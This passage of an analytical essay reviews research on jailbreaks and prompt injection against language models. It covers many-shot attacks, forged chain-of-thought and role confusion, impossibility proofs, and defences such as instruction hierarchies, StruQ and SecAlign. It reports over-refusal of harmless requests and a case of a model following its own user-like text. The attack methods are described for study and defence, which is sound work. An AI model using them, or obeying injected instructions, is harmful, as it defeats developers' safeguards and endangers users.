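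Chen and colleagues explain the movement as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which reading examples has roughly the same effect as training on them. Previous work on simplified transformers offers some support for this. But part of Chen and colleagues' derivation defines the effect of the context as a small training step, so it can't establish that the model behaves this way.

They also describe the added refusal as pulling the representation of the request back into the safe region. But text placed after the request can't change that representation, because in models like these each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The refusal can affect only what comes after it, including the answer. The defence may still work, but for a different reason.

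They tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two open models, against four kinds of context-based attack. They report that it substantially reduced attack success while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. In the worked example above, one refusal would need to multiply the odds of the safe mode by about a million to cancel twenty harmful examples. Chen and colleagues argue that an explicit refusal has an unusually strong effect, because safety training maps a wide range of harmful requests onto a narrow set of responses. Even so, if the odds formula is roughly right, an attacker can overcome any fixed effect by adding more examples, just as they can overcome a lower starting point.

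Schaeffer, a co-author of the many-shot study, reports that another change to the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Too much counter-evidence, however, can lower a model's scores on standard benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues added eight benign examples to every prompt, the average score of Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 79.1 to 76.8, and that of Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model they reported, fell from 59.2 to 56.1. They therefore propose adding the examples only when a separate detector rates the input as uncertain.

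### Conflicts and gaps in safety training

Earlier work put more of the blame on the training method. In 2023, Wei and colleagues described two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives: developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. When Anil and colleagues added an attack of this kind to their harmful examples, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tested.

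The second failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more languages, styles and formats than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without recognising it as one to refuse. The poetry attack on 31 systems fits this description. One of its researchers, Piercosma Bisconti, told The Spokesman-Review that poetry was only one example and that nearly any change of style could work. That is probably too strong as a general rule. Some apparent gaps may also come from poor measurement, as with the translation attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

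*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* describes another gap, shallow refusals. If training changes only the first few tokens of an answer, then once an answer starts without the usual refusal, the model continues much as it would have without safety training. This results from how developers trained the model, not from the transformer architecture, and they can train it to refuse partway through an answer.

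Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider safety policy at that stage, so a refusal no longer has to depend on the opening words of the answer. Ye and colleagues cite OpenAI's own figures, in which standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on six of its models, including o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5. But the reasoning also gave attackers a new kind of text to imitate.

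### Judging who is speaking

Ye and colleagues tested an attack they call chain-of-thought forgery, in which the attacker's message includes text that imitates the model's own reasoning. They sent one message for each request, with no repeated attempts and no access to the model's weights. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against o4-mini and two open OpenAI models, and between 17% and 52% of the time against the GPT-5 versions.

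Forged reasoning that gave absurd reasons for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible reasons. The style of the forgeries mattered far more. When the researchers had another model rephrase them to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. If the models had complied because of the argument, we would expect its quality to matter more than its style.

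They then built a tool to measure which role a model internally assigns to text. They put identical copies of neutral web passages inside the markers for each role, such as user, reasoning or tool result. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker.

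The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. With the correct markers, the probe assigned an average probability of 85% to the model's reasoning being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed every marker and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's. They saw a similar effect across four models and 200 real conversations. When the markers labelled text in the style of a user as tool output, the probe still assigned a 76–88% probability to it being a user's.

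The measurements also predicted which attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 forgery attempts, with and without the characteristic style, by how strongly the probe classified the forged text as reasoning. Success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. In a separate test of prompt injection, they made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, hiding the same command in web pages with different descriptions of where it came from. Success rose from 2% where the command looked least like a user's to 70% where it looked most like one. Sometimes simply claiming that the text came from the user changed the measurement.

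Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. In a longer write-up, Ye and colleagues describe cases in which Claude wrote something that sounded like a user's command and later followed it as if the user had given it.

The results are good evidence that models infer roles from unreliable clues, but some of the conclusions are overstated. Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal activity), yet their probe learned to tell the markers apart on neutral text, so the model does record them. The experiments show that style usually outweighs the marker when the two conflict. The shared channel makes this possible, but a model learns how much to rely on each clue, so role confusion is at least partly a training problem. The probe results also come from only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion weights.

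### Can training remove the confusion?

A July 2026 MIT Technology Review article on the work, *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, reports that the researchers claim no amount of training will fully solve the problem. Their paper is more cautious and lists as an open question how design and training could separate roles cleanly. In the article, Ye himself says there is "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable.

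They criticise current training for teaching models to recognise known attacks. A model that has only learned to spot suspicious requests has to learn about each new kind, whereas one that correctly perceived a command as part of a web page could ignore it however it was worded. Jasmine Cui, a co-author, compares the current approach to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, which can never be complete.

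By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models could mostly resist chain-of-thought forgery. They think these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, without getting better at perceiving roles. If so, a model that doubts its own reasoning benefits less from it, and people can no longer rely on the written reasoning to explain what the model does. Likewise, an agent that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse its real user. This is the researchers' interpretation of the models' behaviour, and they haven't shown what happens inside them.

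Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who likes the paper, gives developers more credit. He told the magazine that they combine training with other techniques, such as monitoring models after release. He said this "works pretty well," because leading models are now much harder to prompt-inject, but may not be enough for highly sensitive uses.

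## What do the impossibility proofs show?

A mathematical proof could show that every future model will share the weaknesses of existing ones, if its assumptions held for every model anyone might build. Experiments on existing models can't show this. Four proofs published between 2023 and 2026 were meant to establish conclusions of this kind. They concern whether inputs that defeat a defence exist, so they bear mainly on absolute resistance. None of them depends on attention or any other feature specific to transformers. Their assumptions differ widely, and in one case the conclusion doesn't follow from the proof.

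### A bad component that a long prompt can bring out

The odds formula for harmful examples treated a model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn a similar picture into a theorem. They write the probability that the model gives to any text as a mixture:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. Safety training makes α small. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the model's behaviour is the average score of the next sentence it produces.

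The bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever text precedes it. The bad component must also remain distinguishable from the good one. When P₋ generates a text, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must average more than β, however long the text already is.

Under these conditions, for any small number ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A sufficient length for that prompt is

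(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The logarithms are natural, and the unit of length is the sentence.

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the bad component generates. Each sentence raises the log-odds of P₋ by more than β on average, so n sentences raise them by more than βn on average. At least one sequence of n sentences must raise them by at least the average amount, and that sequence is the prompt. The term log 1/α offsets the bad component's low starting weight, and the other two terms bring the good component's remaining influence below ε.

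With β = 0.5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 1.65. If α is one in a million and ε is 0.01, the prompt length is 2 × (13.8 + 4.6 + 1.4), or about 40 sentences. If better safety training made the bad component a million times rarer, so that α was one in a trillion, the length would rise only to about 67 sentences, perhaps three pages of text.

| Starting weight α | β = 0.005 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
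|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about 4,000 sentences | 40 | 4 |
| 10⁻¹² | about 6,700 | 67 | 7 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | about 12,300 | 123 | 12 |

A tiny β therefore protects the model much better than a tiny α. If the two components are hard to tell apart, each sentence provides little evidence for the bad one, and the attacker needs a very long prompt. A short context window could also help. If the window held only 30 sentences, the theorem would guarantee nothing for the 40-sentence case. A shorter prompt might still work because the formula gives a sufficient length, not the minimum.

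If α is zero, the theorem doesn't apply. A developer might try to make α zero by removing the relevant knowledge from the model, but α can also be zero in a model that sometimes misbehaves. For example, a model might produce a harmful sentence one time in a million whatever text comes before it, even a page of other harmful sentences, so no prompt can change that rate. This model has no component of fixed weight that keeps misbehaving, because long runs of harmful sentences are far too improbable.

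The paper's abstract claims too broadly that, within the framework, prompts can trigger any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of exhibiting. The imaginary model is a counterexample unless one also assumes a distinguishable bad component. Nobody could manipulate it through context, though it would still fail the standard of absolute resistance, since someone who kept asking would eventually get something harmful. Wolf and colleagues assume a model that responds to bad context with bad behaviour and calculate how much bad context is enough, but they don't prove that a model must respond this way.

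In-context learning suggests that the assumption is roughly realistic, though β is probably not constant. If it were, the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer would fall in a roughly straight line as the prompt grew, until it neared zero. Anil and colleagues instead found a power law in their many-shot experiments, which means that later examples added less than earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues can relax their condition to let β shrink as a power law, but the required prompt length may then depend on α differently.

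They also tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a small open model. Nobody can extract a model's true components, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for P₋. When they fed the copy's sentences to the original model, the original's behaviour changed after about three sentences. Across their experiments, they estimated β at 5 to 20 and log 1/α at 18 to 30. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives prompt lengths of about one to seven sentences.

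The experiments behind these figures tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the score covers only the next sentence. The figures don't apply to weapon recipes, because one rude sentence is much easier to obtain than several pages of correct technical instructions. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the theory could use paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change the values of α and β.

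The estimated β was about five times smaller for the same model before safety training. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. If training in the worked example cut α from one in a million to one in a trillion but raised β from 0.5 to 2.5, the sufficient length would fall from 40 sentences to about 13. Less text would then be enough to make the safer-looking model misbehave. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and it rests on stand-ins for the real components.

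The theorem also extends to some common precautions. If the developer puts a message about good behaviour at the start of the context, the length of text sufficient for an attack grows in proportion to the length of that message. In the Llama experiment, the default message delayed the change by about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to supply more text to outweigh them. If the system generates n answers and delivers the best-behaved one, the attacker needs at most another (log n)/β sentences. With β at 0.5, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds at most about 14 sentences. But this part of the theorem assumes that the system must deliver one of its answers, so it doesn't cover a filter that can reject all of them.

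### Harmful answers that remain possible

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) use a more geometrical argument to conclude that jailbreaks are unavoidable. They split each prompt into a concept, the information requested, and a query, how the request is phrased. An attacker keeps the concept, such as how to make a certain weapon, and changes the query, perhaps by presenting the request as part of a story.

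For any harmful concept, a model has n possible answers, of which some are harmful, some are safe and a few are irrelevant. Given a prompt, the model assigns each answer a probability, and the n probabilities add up to one. Each such set of probabilities is a point in a shape called a simplex, which for three answers is a triangle with one answer at each corner. Su and colleagues define the harmful zone as the part of the simplex where the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p. The threshold p can be low, because an attacker can repeat the prompt.

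The proof needs an assumption about what safety training leaves behind, namely that harmful answers from pretraining are still possible afterwards. Su and colleagues support this with the mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual version includes a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point. The ideal solution to that problem has the form

P_after(answer) = P_before(answer) · exp(reward/λ) / Z

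where λ sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An exponential is never zero, so an answer that was possible before this training remains possible after it. This is a good argument against absolute resistance from this kind of training. It says little about practical resistance, because the probability could fall so low that the answer would never appear in the lifetime of the product.

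The other main assumption is that the attacker can move the model's response by a distance of at most ε by changing the query. Su and colleagues present this as a limit on the attacker's power. However, in the proof they count a model as safe only if its response to the plain request lies further than ε from the harmful zone, so they also assume that the attacker can always move the response the full distance toward that zone. This assumption directly implies that a jailbreak exists for any model whose response starts within ε of the zone.

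The remaining task is to show that training is unlikely to put a model out of reach. Writing V for the estimated share of the simplex that lies out of reach, the theorem gives

P(a jailbreak exists) ≥ 1 − g · V, with V = 1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from zero to one, and a is larger when more of the possible answers are harmful. V therefore shrinks when the attacker is stronger or more of the answers are harmful. The factor g is the greatest density with which training places models in the safe region, divided by the density that a uniform random choice of points would give.

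Suppose V is 1%. If g is 10, meaning that training places models in the safe region at most ten times as densely as chance would, the probability of a jailbreak is at least 90%. If g is 100, the lower bound is zero and the theorem provides no information. Safety training aims to make g as large as possible, so whether the bound is informative depends on a number that the theorem does not determine. Su and colleagues acknowledge this condition, saying that the result holds unless training concentrates models in an extremely safe area.

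A model can make harmful answers unlikely without learning a separate refusal for each one. It can give a single refusal a probability of 99.9999% and divide the remaining 0.0001% among a million harmful answers. Some researchers doubt that training can do this, because a harmful answer has a vast number of possible wordings and people can write only a limited number of safe ones. The number of wordings determines how much of the simplex, the space of possible probability distributions over answers, is harmful. That would matter if developers picked models at random, but it doesn't determine where in the simplex a training method will put a model.

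Su and colleagues also used their analysis to improve safety training. For harmful prompts, they trained the model to stay close to the response it gave when a reminder about ethical standards came before the prompt, rather than to its old response. Across ten kinds of attack and a plain request, the average success rate fell from 42.0% with a standard training method to 37.0% with theirs on one set of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The model scored 6.3 on a test of helpfulness before either kind of training, 6.8 after the standard method and 6.6 after the modified one. The gains are modest, but they show that the success rate can fall even if jailbreaks are unavoidable in the theorem's sense, which concerns only whether one exists.

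The theorem includes a limit on the attacker, so it comes closer than Wolf and colleagues' to addressing practical resistance. Su and colleagues suggest that ε might correspond to the attacker's computing budget. But ε is a distance between two sets of probabilities, and the theorem gives no way to convert it into dollars or attempts.

### An unprovable truth about a blocked prompt

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broadest claim. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it, and that this applies to AI systems of every design, including future superintelligent ones. He starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

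Vassilev uses "guardrails" for the policies, filters and monitoring that enforce an organisation's rules. He models them as a checker C, which takes a statement T and a proposed proof p and returns 1 if p is a valid proof of T. He defines Γ as the set of prompts that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks. The theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p, which means the checker accepts no proof of T.

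The proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text to it.
2. Choose a number n, and for each prompt x in Γ consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many prompts in Γ.
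3. Now write a program that searches through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, the program outputs that prompt and stops.
4. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes up about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the code takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would output a prompt that no program of a million bits or less can output. But the program itself is only about 10,020 bits long, which is a contradiction. So it never stops, and the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

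This is a legitimate way to find truths that a checker can't prove, but those truths are about the length of computer programs. Whether a short program can output a prompt has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail will stop it. The same argument works for even numbers. For infinitely many of them, nobody could prove that every program that outputs the number is longer than a million bits, but anyone can tell that the number is even from its last digit.

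The theorem holds even for a guardrail that refuses every prompt. Γ then contains every possible prompt, and each step of the proof still works, so there are truths about program length that the checker can't prove. But no prompt gets past this guardrail, so the theorem can't imply that every system has a jailbreak.

The prompt x in the proof comes from Γ, the set of prompts that the policy blocks. Step 3 searches through Γ, so it needs a program that can identify blocked prompts. A jailbreak would be a harmful prompt outside Γ, and the argument doesn't produce one.

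Before the proof, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement a checker might assess, that x is an adversarial prompt the policy deems unacceptable, but the proof itself uses the statement about program length. Even if he had shown that some harmful prompts can't be proved harmful, a jailbreak wouldn't necessarily follow, because a guardrail could refuse every prompt it couldn't prove safe. That might cause a great many false refusals, so a theorem about usefulness and safety together could still be possible, but this one has no condition about usefulness. Other arguments, from cryptography and the theory of undecidable problems, concern what filters can detect and don't depend on this proof.

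Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, whose context windows are finite. In one of the proof's two cases, programs of length n or less can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false for every such prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker correctly never accepts a proof of that statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove, so a false one doesn't satisfy it.

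In the other case, some blocked prompt needs a program longer than n, and the argument continues as before. It works only if n can be made much larger than the length of the search program. A finite window limits n, because a program can always output a prompt by storing a copy of it, so no prompt needs a program longer than the longest prompt plus a little code. If the window is very large, the argument may work for some range of n, but even then it proves something only about program length. A guardrail that refuses everything is still a counterexample to the conclusion about jailbreaks.

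Vassilev makes a stronger point when he observes that nobody can test every prompt that fits into a modern context window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. This rules out exhaustive testing, but not every other kind of guarantee. A mathematician can prove that a sorting program works on all lists without running it on each one. Language models are much harder to analyse because harm is difficult to specify and recognise, a problem the theorem doesn't address.

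His informal case rests on ambiguity. For example, a question about breaking bank encryption could come from a historian or a thief. This is the dual-use problem again, and it supports the claim that deception is hard to prevent, but not that every guardrail has a gap. He also argues that a finite set of rules can't cover the limitless ways of hiding harmful intent in language, but a single rule, such as "refuse everything", can cover infinitely many inputs.

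Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on his theorem, because managing the risk would be sensible even if absolute resistance were possible but nobody had achieved it. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them, so that prompts that worked against the old policy may fail against the new one. He also includes monitoring among the guardrails a system should have, and he points out that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing a prompt.

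### Rewriting dangerous prompts without changing safe ones

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower kind of defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. The wrapper is a function D that turns a prompt x into another prompt D(x). A second function f scores each prompt by how far the model's response departs from what the developer wants. Prompts that score below a threshold τ count as safe.

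They consider three properties:

- The wrapper is continuous if similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so that D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- It is complete if every rewritten prompt is safe, so that f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

The theorem is that no wrapper can have all three, provided that f is also continuous, that some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected. A connected space is all in one piece, like an unbroken line. (The space must also meet a technical condition that keeps distinct points apart.)

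For example, suppose each point on a line from 0 to 1 is a prompt whose harm score equals its position, and the threshold is 0.5. To preserve utility, the wrapper must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous, its output can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged too. But that prompt's score is not below the threshold, so the wrapper isn't complete.

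In this example, the wrapper can fail at only one point, 0.5. Suppose it sends every point x above 0.5 to 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. This wrapper is continuous, leaves all safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe. If the developer sets the threshold slightly below the level at which responses become harmful, the failure at the threshold does no harm. The wrapper then alters some harmless prompts just below that level, but on this line the margin can be as narrow as the developer likes. Bhatt and colleagues accept the general point and advise developers to set the threshold so that behaviour at the boundary is benign.

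They have a stronger theorem in which a whole region of prompts remains unsafe. It needs another condition:

G > ℓ(K + 1)

G is how steeply harm rises at the boundary, K is a limit on how much the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is how quickly harm changes in the direction the wrapper moves prompts. The condition holds if harm rises faster than the wrapper can reduce it. On the line above, G, ℓ and K are all 1, so the condition fails because 1 is not greater than 2, and no unsafe region remains. More generally, the condition can't hold if harm changes at the same rate in every direction.

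Continuity is also awkward to apply to text. A series of numbers can get closer and closer to 0.5 without reaching it, but no series of prompts can approach "How do I bake bread?" in this way. Prompts are separate points, so the space of real prompts is not connected in the usual sense, and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Bhatt and colleagues deal with this by fitting a continuous surface through a finite set of observed prompts and scores. The theorem holds for every such surface, but the point at which the wrapper fails may lie between real prompts and not correspond to anything a user could type.

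The paper also proves a version for finite sets, which needs no continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. If u is an unsafe prompt and D(u) is its safe rewrite, the wrapper leaves D(u) unchanged, so u and D(u) both end up as D(u).

If a wrapper turns a request for a weapon recipe into a question about laboratory safety, the model receives the same text as it would from someone who had asked about laboratory safety. This loss of information is hardly a defect; Bhatt and colleagues say it is how the defence works. The main practical consequence is that any system for detecting attackers must look at the original prompt, because the rewritten one no longer shows that an attack took place.

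The main theorem doesn't cover outright blocking, because a system that replaces every unsafe prompt with a fixed refusal changes abruptly at the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts, so it isn't continuous. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude blocklists, discrete classifiers, output filters, human review, systems that may reject a prompt, safety training, and changes to the model's architecture. They are less careful in their introduction, where they list input classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure they are studying. The theorem doesn't limit the filters that developers put around their leading models, because those filters can block a response.

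The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions describe a real defence. To test that, they ran experiments on two OpenAI models. They arranged prompts on a grid by how indirect the request was and how much it appealed to authority, and had another model score the responses. In the largest run, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 of the 82 filled cells were unsafe.

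In the basic test, the theorem correctly predicted all 66 cells that would remain unsafe, but the "defence" left every prompt unchanged, so those cells could hardly have become safe. A second test used a smooth defence that did move the prompts, though almost at right angles to the direction in which harm fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. This is consistent with the theorem, but the test was not demanding because the defence was barely aimed at reducing harm.

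Another experiment is more encouraging for defenders. Bhatt and colleagues simulated discontinuous defences, which could make a prompt jump up to a set number of steps across the grid. The number of unsafe cells left was 55 with one step, 29 with three, 3 with five and zero with eight. But the simulation was given every cell's score in advance. A real defence has to work out which prompts are unsafe, and the theorem assumes this is already known, because it starts with the function f.

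### The cost of finding the input

A proof that a jailbreak exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, just as the existence of correct passwords doesn't make a bank's website insecure.

How many tries it takes to find a given jailbreak depends heavily on what the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose the jailbreak consists of 40 sentences, with 1,000 candidates for each, only one of which is right. If the attacker learns only whether the whole prompt worked, there are 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, combinations to try. If the attacker can tell whether each sentence is right before moving on to the next, 40,000 tries are enough, which would cost $40 at a tenth of a cent per try.

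In Wolf and colleagues' model, each well-chosen sentence raises the odds of bad behaviour, so an attacker who can read the language model's probabilities can see the progress. An attacker can calculate those probabilities directly for an open model, but the early steps are much harder to see with a closed model that returns only text. If the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million and β = 0.5, the first sentence raises its probability to about 1.65 in a million, and an attacker would need millions of answers to notice the difference.

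Wolf and colleagues also show that most sufficiently long texts generated by the bad component will work as jailbreaks, so an attacker with a good imitation of that component hardly needs to search for one. Their disagreeable copy of Llama 2 was such an imitation. However, anyone able to alter an open model like this doesn't need to jailbreak it. The method would matter more if prompts from an altered open model also worked on a closed one, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

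Defenders have no proof that jailbreaks are hard to find, either. Cryptographers can estimate how much computation it takes to guess a key from the key's length, since each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. None of the four theorems gives a comparable minimum for the effort of finding a jailbreak. A model that takes a 67-sentence prompt to jailbreak isn't necessarily harder to attack than one that takes 40 sentences, if the extra sentences are as easy to find as the others. Developers who claim their system resists jailbreaks in practice therefore have to measure that resistance by having people attack it.

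## Would separating instructions from data remove the weakness?

Databases once had a similar problem. A website that looks up customers by name might insert a visitor's text directly into a command written in SQL, the language that databases use. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name could then make the database run it, and perhaps copy every record. Parameterised queries effectively prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the name separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats anything in the blank as a name.

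In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) trace the problem back to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line as the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, so people could use one to call for free until the phone system moved its signals to a separate channel.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns that prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection, because a database does different things with commands and data, whereas a language model only ever predicts the next token. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking some text as data, only adds the distinction on top of a technology that doesn't have it.

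Separating instructions from data is also harder for a language model than for a database. A database can store a name without understanding it, but a model has to understand an email, including any commands in it, to write a summary. Completely isolating the model from the email's text would make the model useless, because the summary has to depend on what the email says. The text should affect the content of the answer but not which task the model performs.

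### Training a ranking of sources

One remedy is to train the model to rank its sources of instructions, without changing its architecture. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, puts the developer's system message at the top, the user's messages below it, and the results of tools such as web searches at the bottom. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar.

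The researchers made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and put the pieces at different levels. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on these examples did better on all the main tests of resistance than a version trained without them, by as much as 63%. It also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

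OpenAI later added a level for outside developers between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets of responses:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that follow the i-th source's instructions, with sources numbered from most to least trusted. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. Then B₁ contains every response without the PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, B₂ contains the French responses without the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN instead, no response in B₁ satisfies the request, so B₂ is the same as B₁ and the request has no effect.

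Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this rule using tasks that a short program could grade. For each task, an attacking model wrote a lower-ranked message, tested it against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it several times. The attacks therefore became harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improved.

The model's average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about 12% of those attacks still worked. But in ordinary chat, the share of its answers that graders preferred to those of an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes extending the ranking to five levels and penalising violations of the top levels more heavily.

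*Control Illusion*, an academic study by Geng, Li and colleagues (AAAI 2026), found the ranking much less reliable in models from 2024. In its 1,200 tests, the system message and the user asked for incompatible formats, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. When given only one of these instructions, the six models followed it 75–91% of the time. When given both, they obeyed the system message on average between 9.6% of the time (a small Qwen model) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini). The highest rate in any version of the test was 63.8%, by GPT-4o when the system message stressed that the model must always follow the rule.

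Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in the user's message, describing one as supported by 90% of experts and the other as coming from a minority. Among responses that satisfied exactly one instruction, GPT-4o mini followed the majority's instruction 77.8% of the time. In the earlier test, it had followed the system message in only 47.5% of such responses. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that how a text sounds affects how much authority models give it.

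These tests involved formatting, and a model might reasonably treat a developer's preferred length as a default that users can change. Newer models may also do much better. In OpenAI's own test of conflicts between system and user messages, GPT-5-Mini scored 84% before the extra training and 95% after. That test differs too much from the earlier ones to show how much models have improved, but the scores suggest the 2024 results are a poor guide to current models.

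### Markers that an attacker can't type

StruQ, a system by Chen, Piet and colleagues, comes closer to a parameterised query. An application gives it the instruction and the data as two separate inputs. Ordinary software joins them with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't insert them. The researchers fine-tuned models on normal examples and on examples whose data contains an extra instruction that the correct answer ignores.

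This reduced the success rate to below 2% for every hand-written attack tested. On a Llama model, the success rate of attacks that another language model wrote and refined fell from 97% to 9%. But an attack called GCG, which uses the target model's calculations to search for effective strings of characters, still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute part of this weakness to the measure of error that StruQ's training minimises:

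L = −log p(secure answer | input)

Suppose training raises the probability of the secure answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The loss L, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, falls from 6.9 to 4.6. But L doesn't include the probability of the answer the attacker wants, which could still be 1 in 10. SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers and trains it to make the secure one more likely relative to the other.

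In the researchers' tests, hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and attacks found by automated search mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. The simulated attackers could read the model's weights, which real attackers usually can't, and GCG, one of the search methods, took over half an hour per attack.

Later work was less favourable. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that both defences made models somewhat less useful, contrary to the original claims, and reported attack scores as high as 1.00 against a StruQ model. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking fine-tuned defences with attacks designed around the model's architecture. According to *Twin Agent* (2026), such training helps but leaves models vulnerable to adaptive attacks, although attacks on the strongest recent models seem to need fairly long injected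 texts.

Deleting forged markers keeps the labels correct, but an attacker can still look for text that makes the model respond to them wrongly.

### Labelling every token

A marker at the start of a document may have little influence thousands of tokens later. Some researchers therefore label each token as instruction or data by changing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model's first layer.

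*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second list of numbers that represents the token's source:

input = E_token[x] + E_source[h], with h = 0, 1, 2 or 3

Here x is the token and h is its level in a four-level ranking. The model learns the four source lists during fine-tuning, so the same word enters the network as different numbers depending on whether it came from the developer or a web page.

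Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead. They leave instruction tokens unchanged, but for data tokens they split the embedding into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

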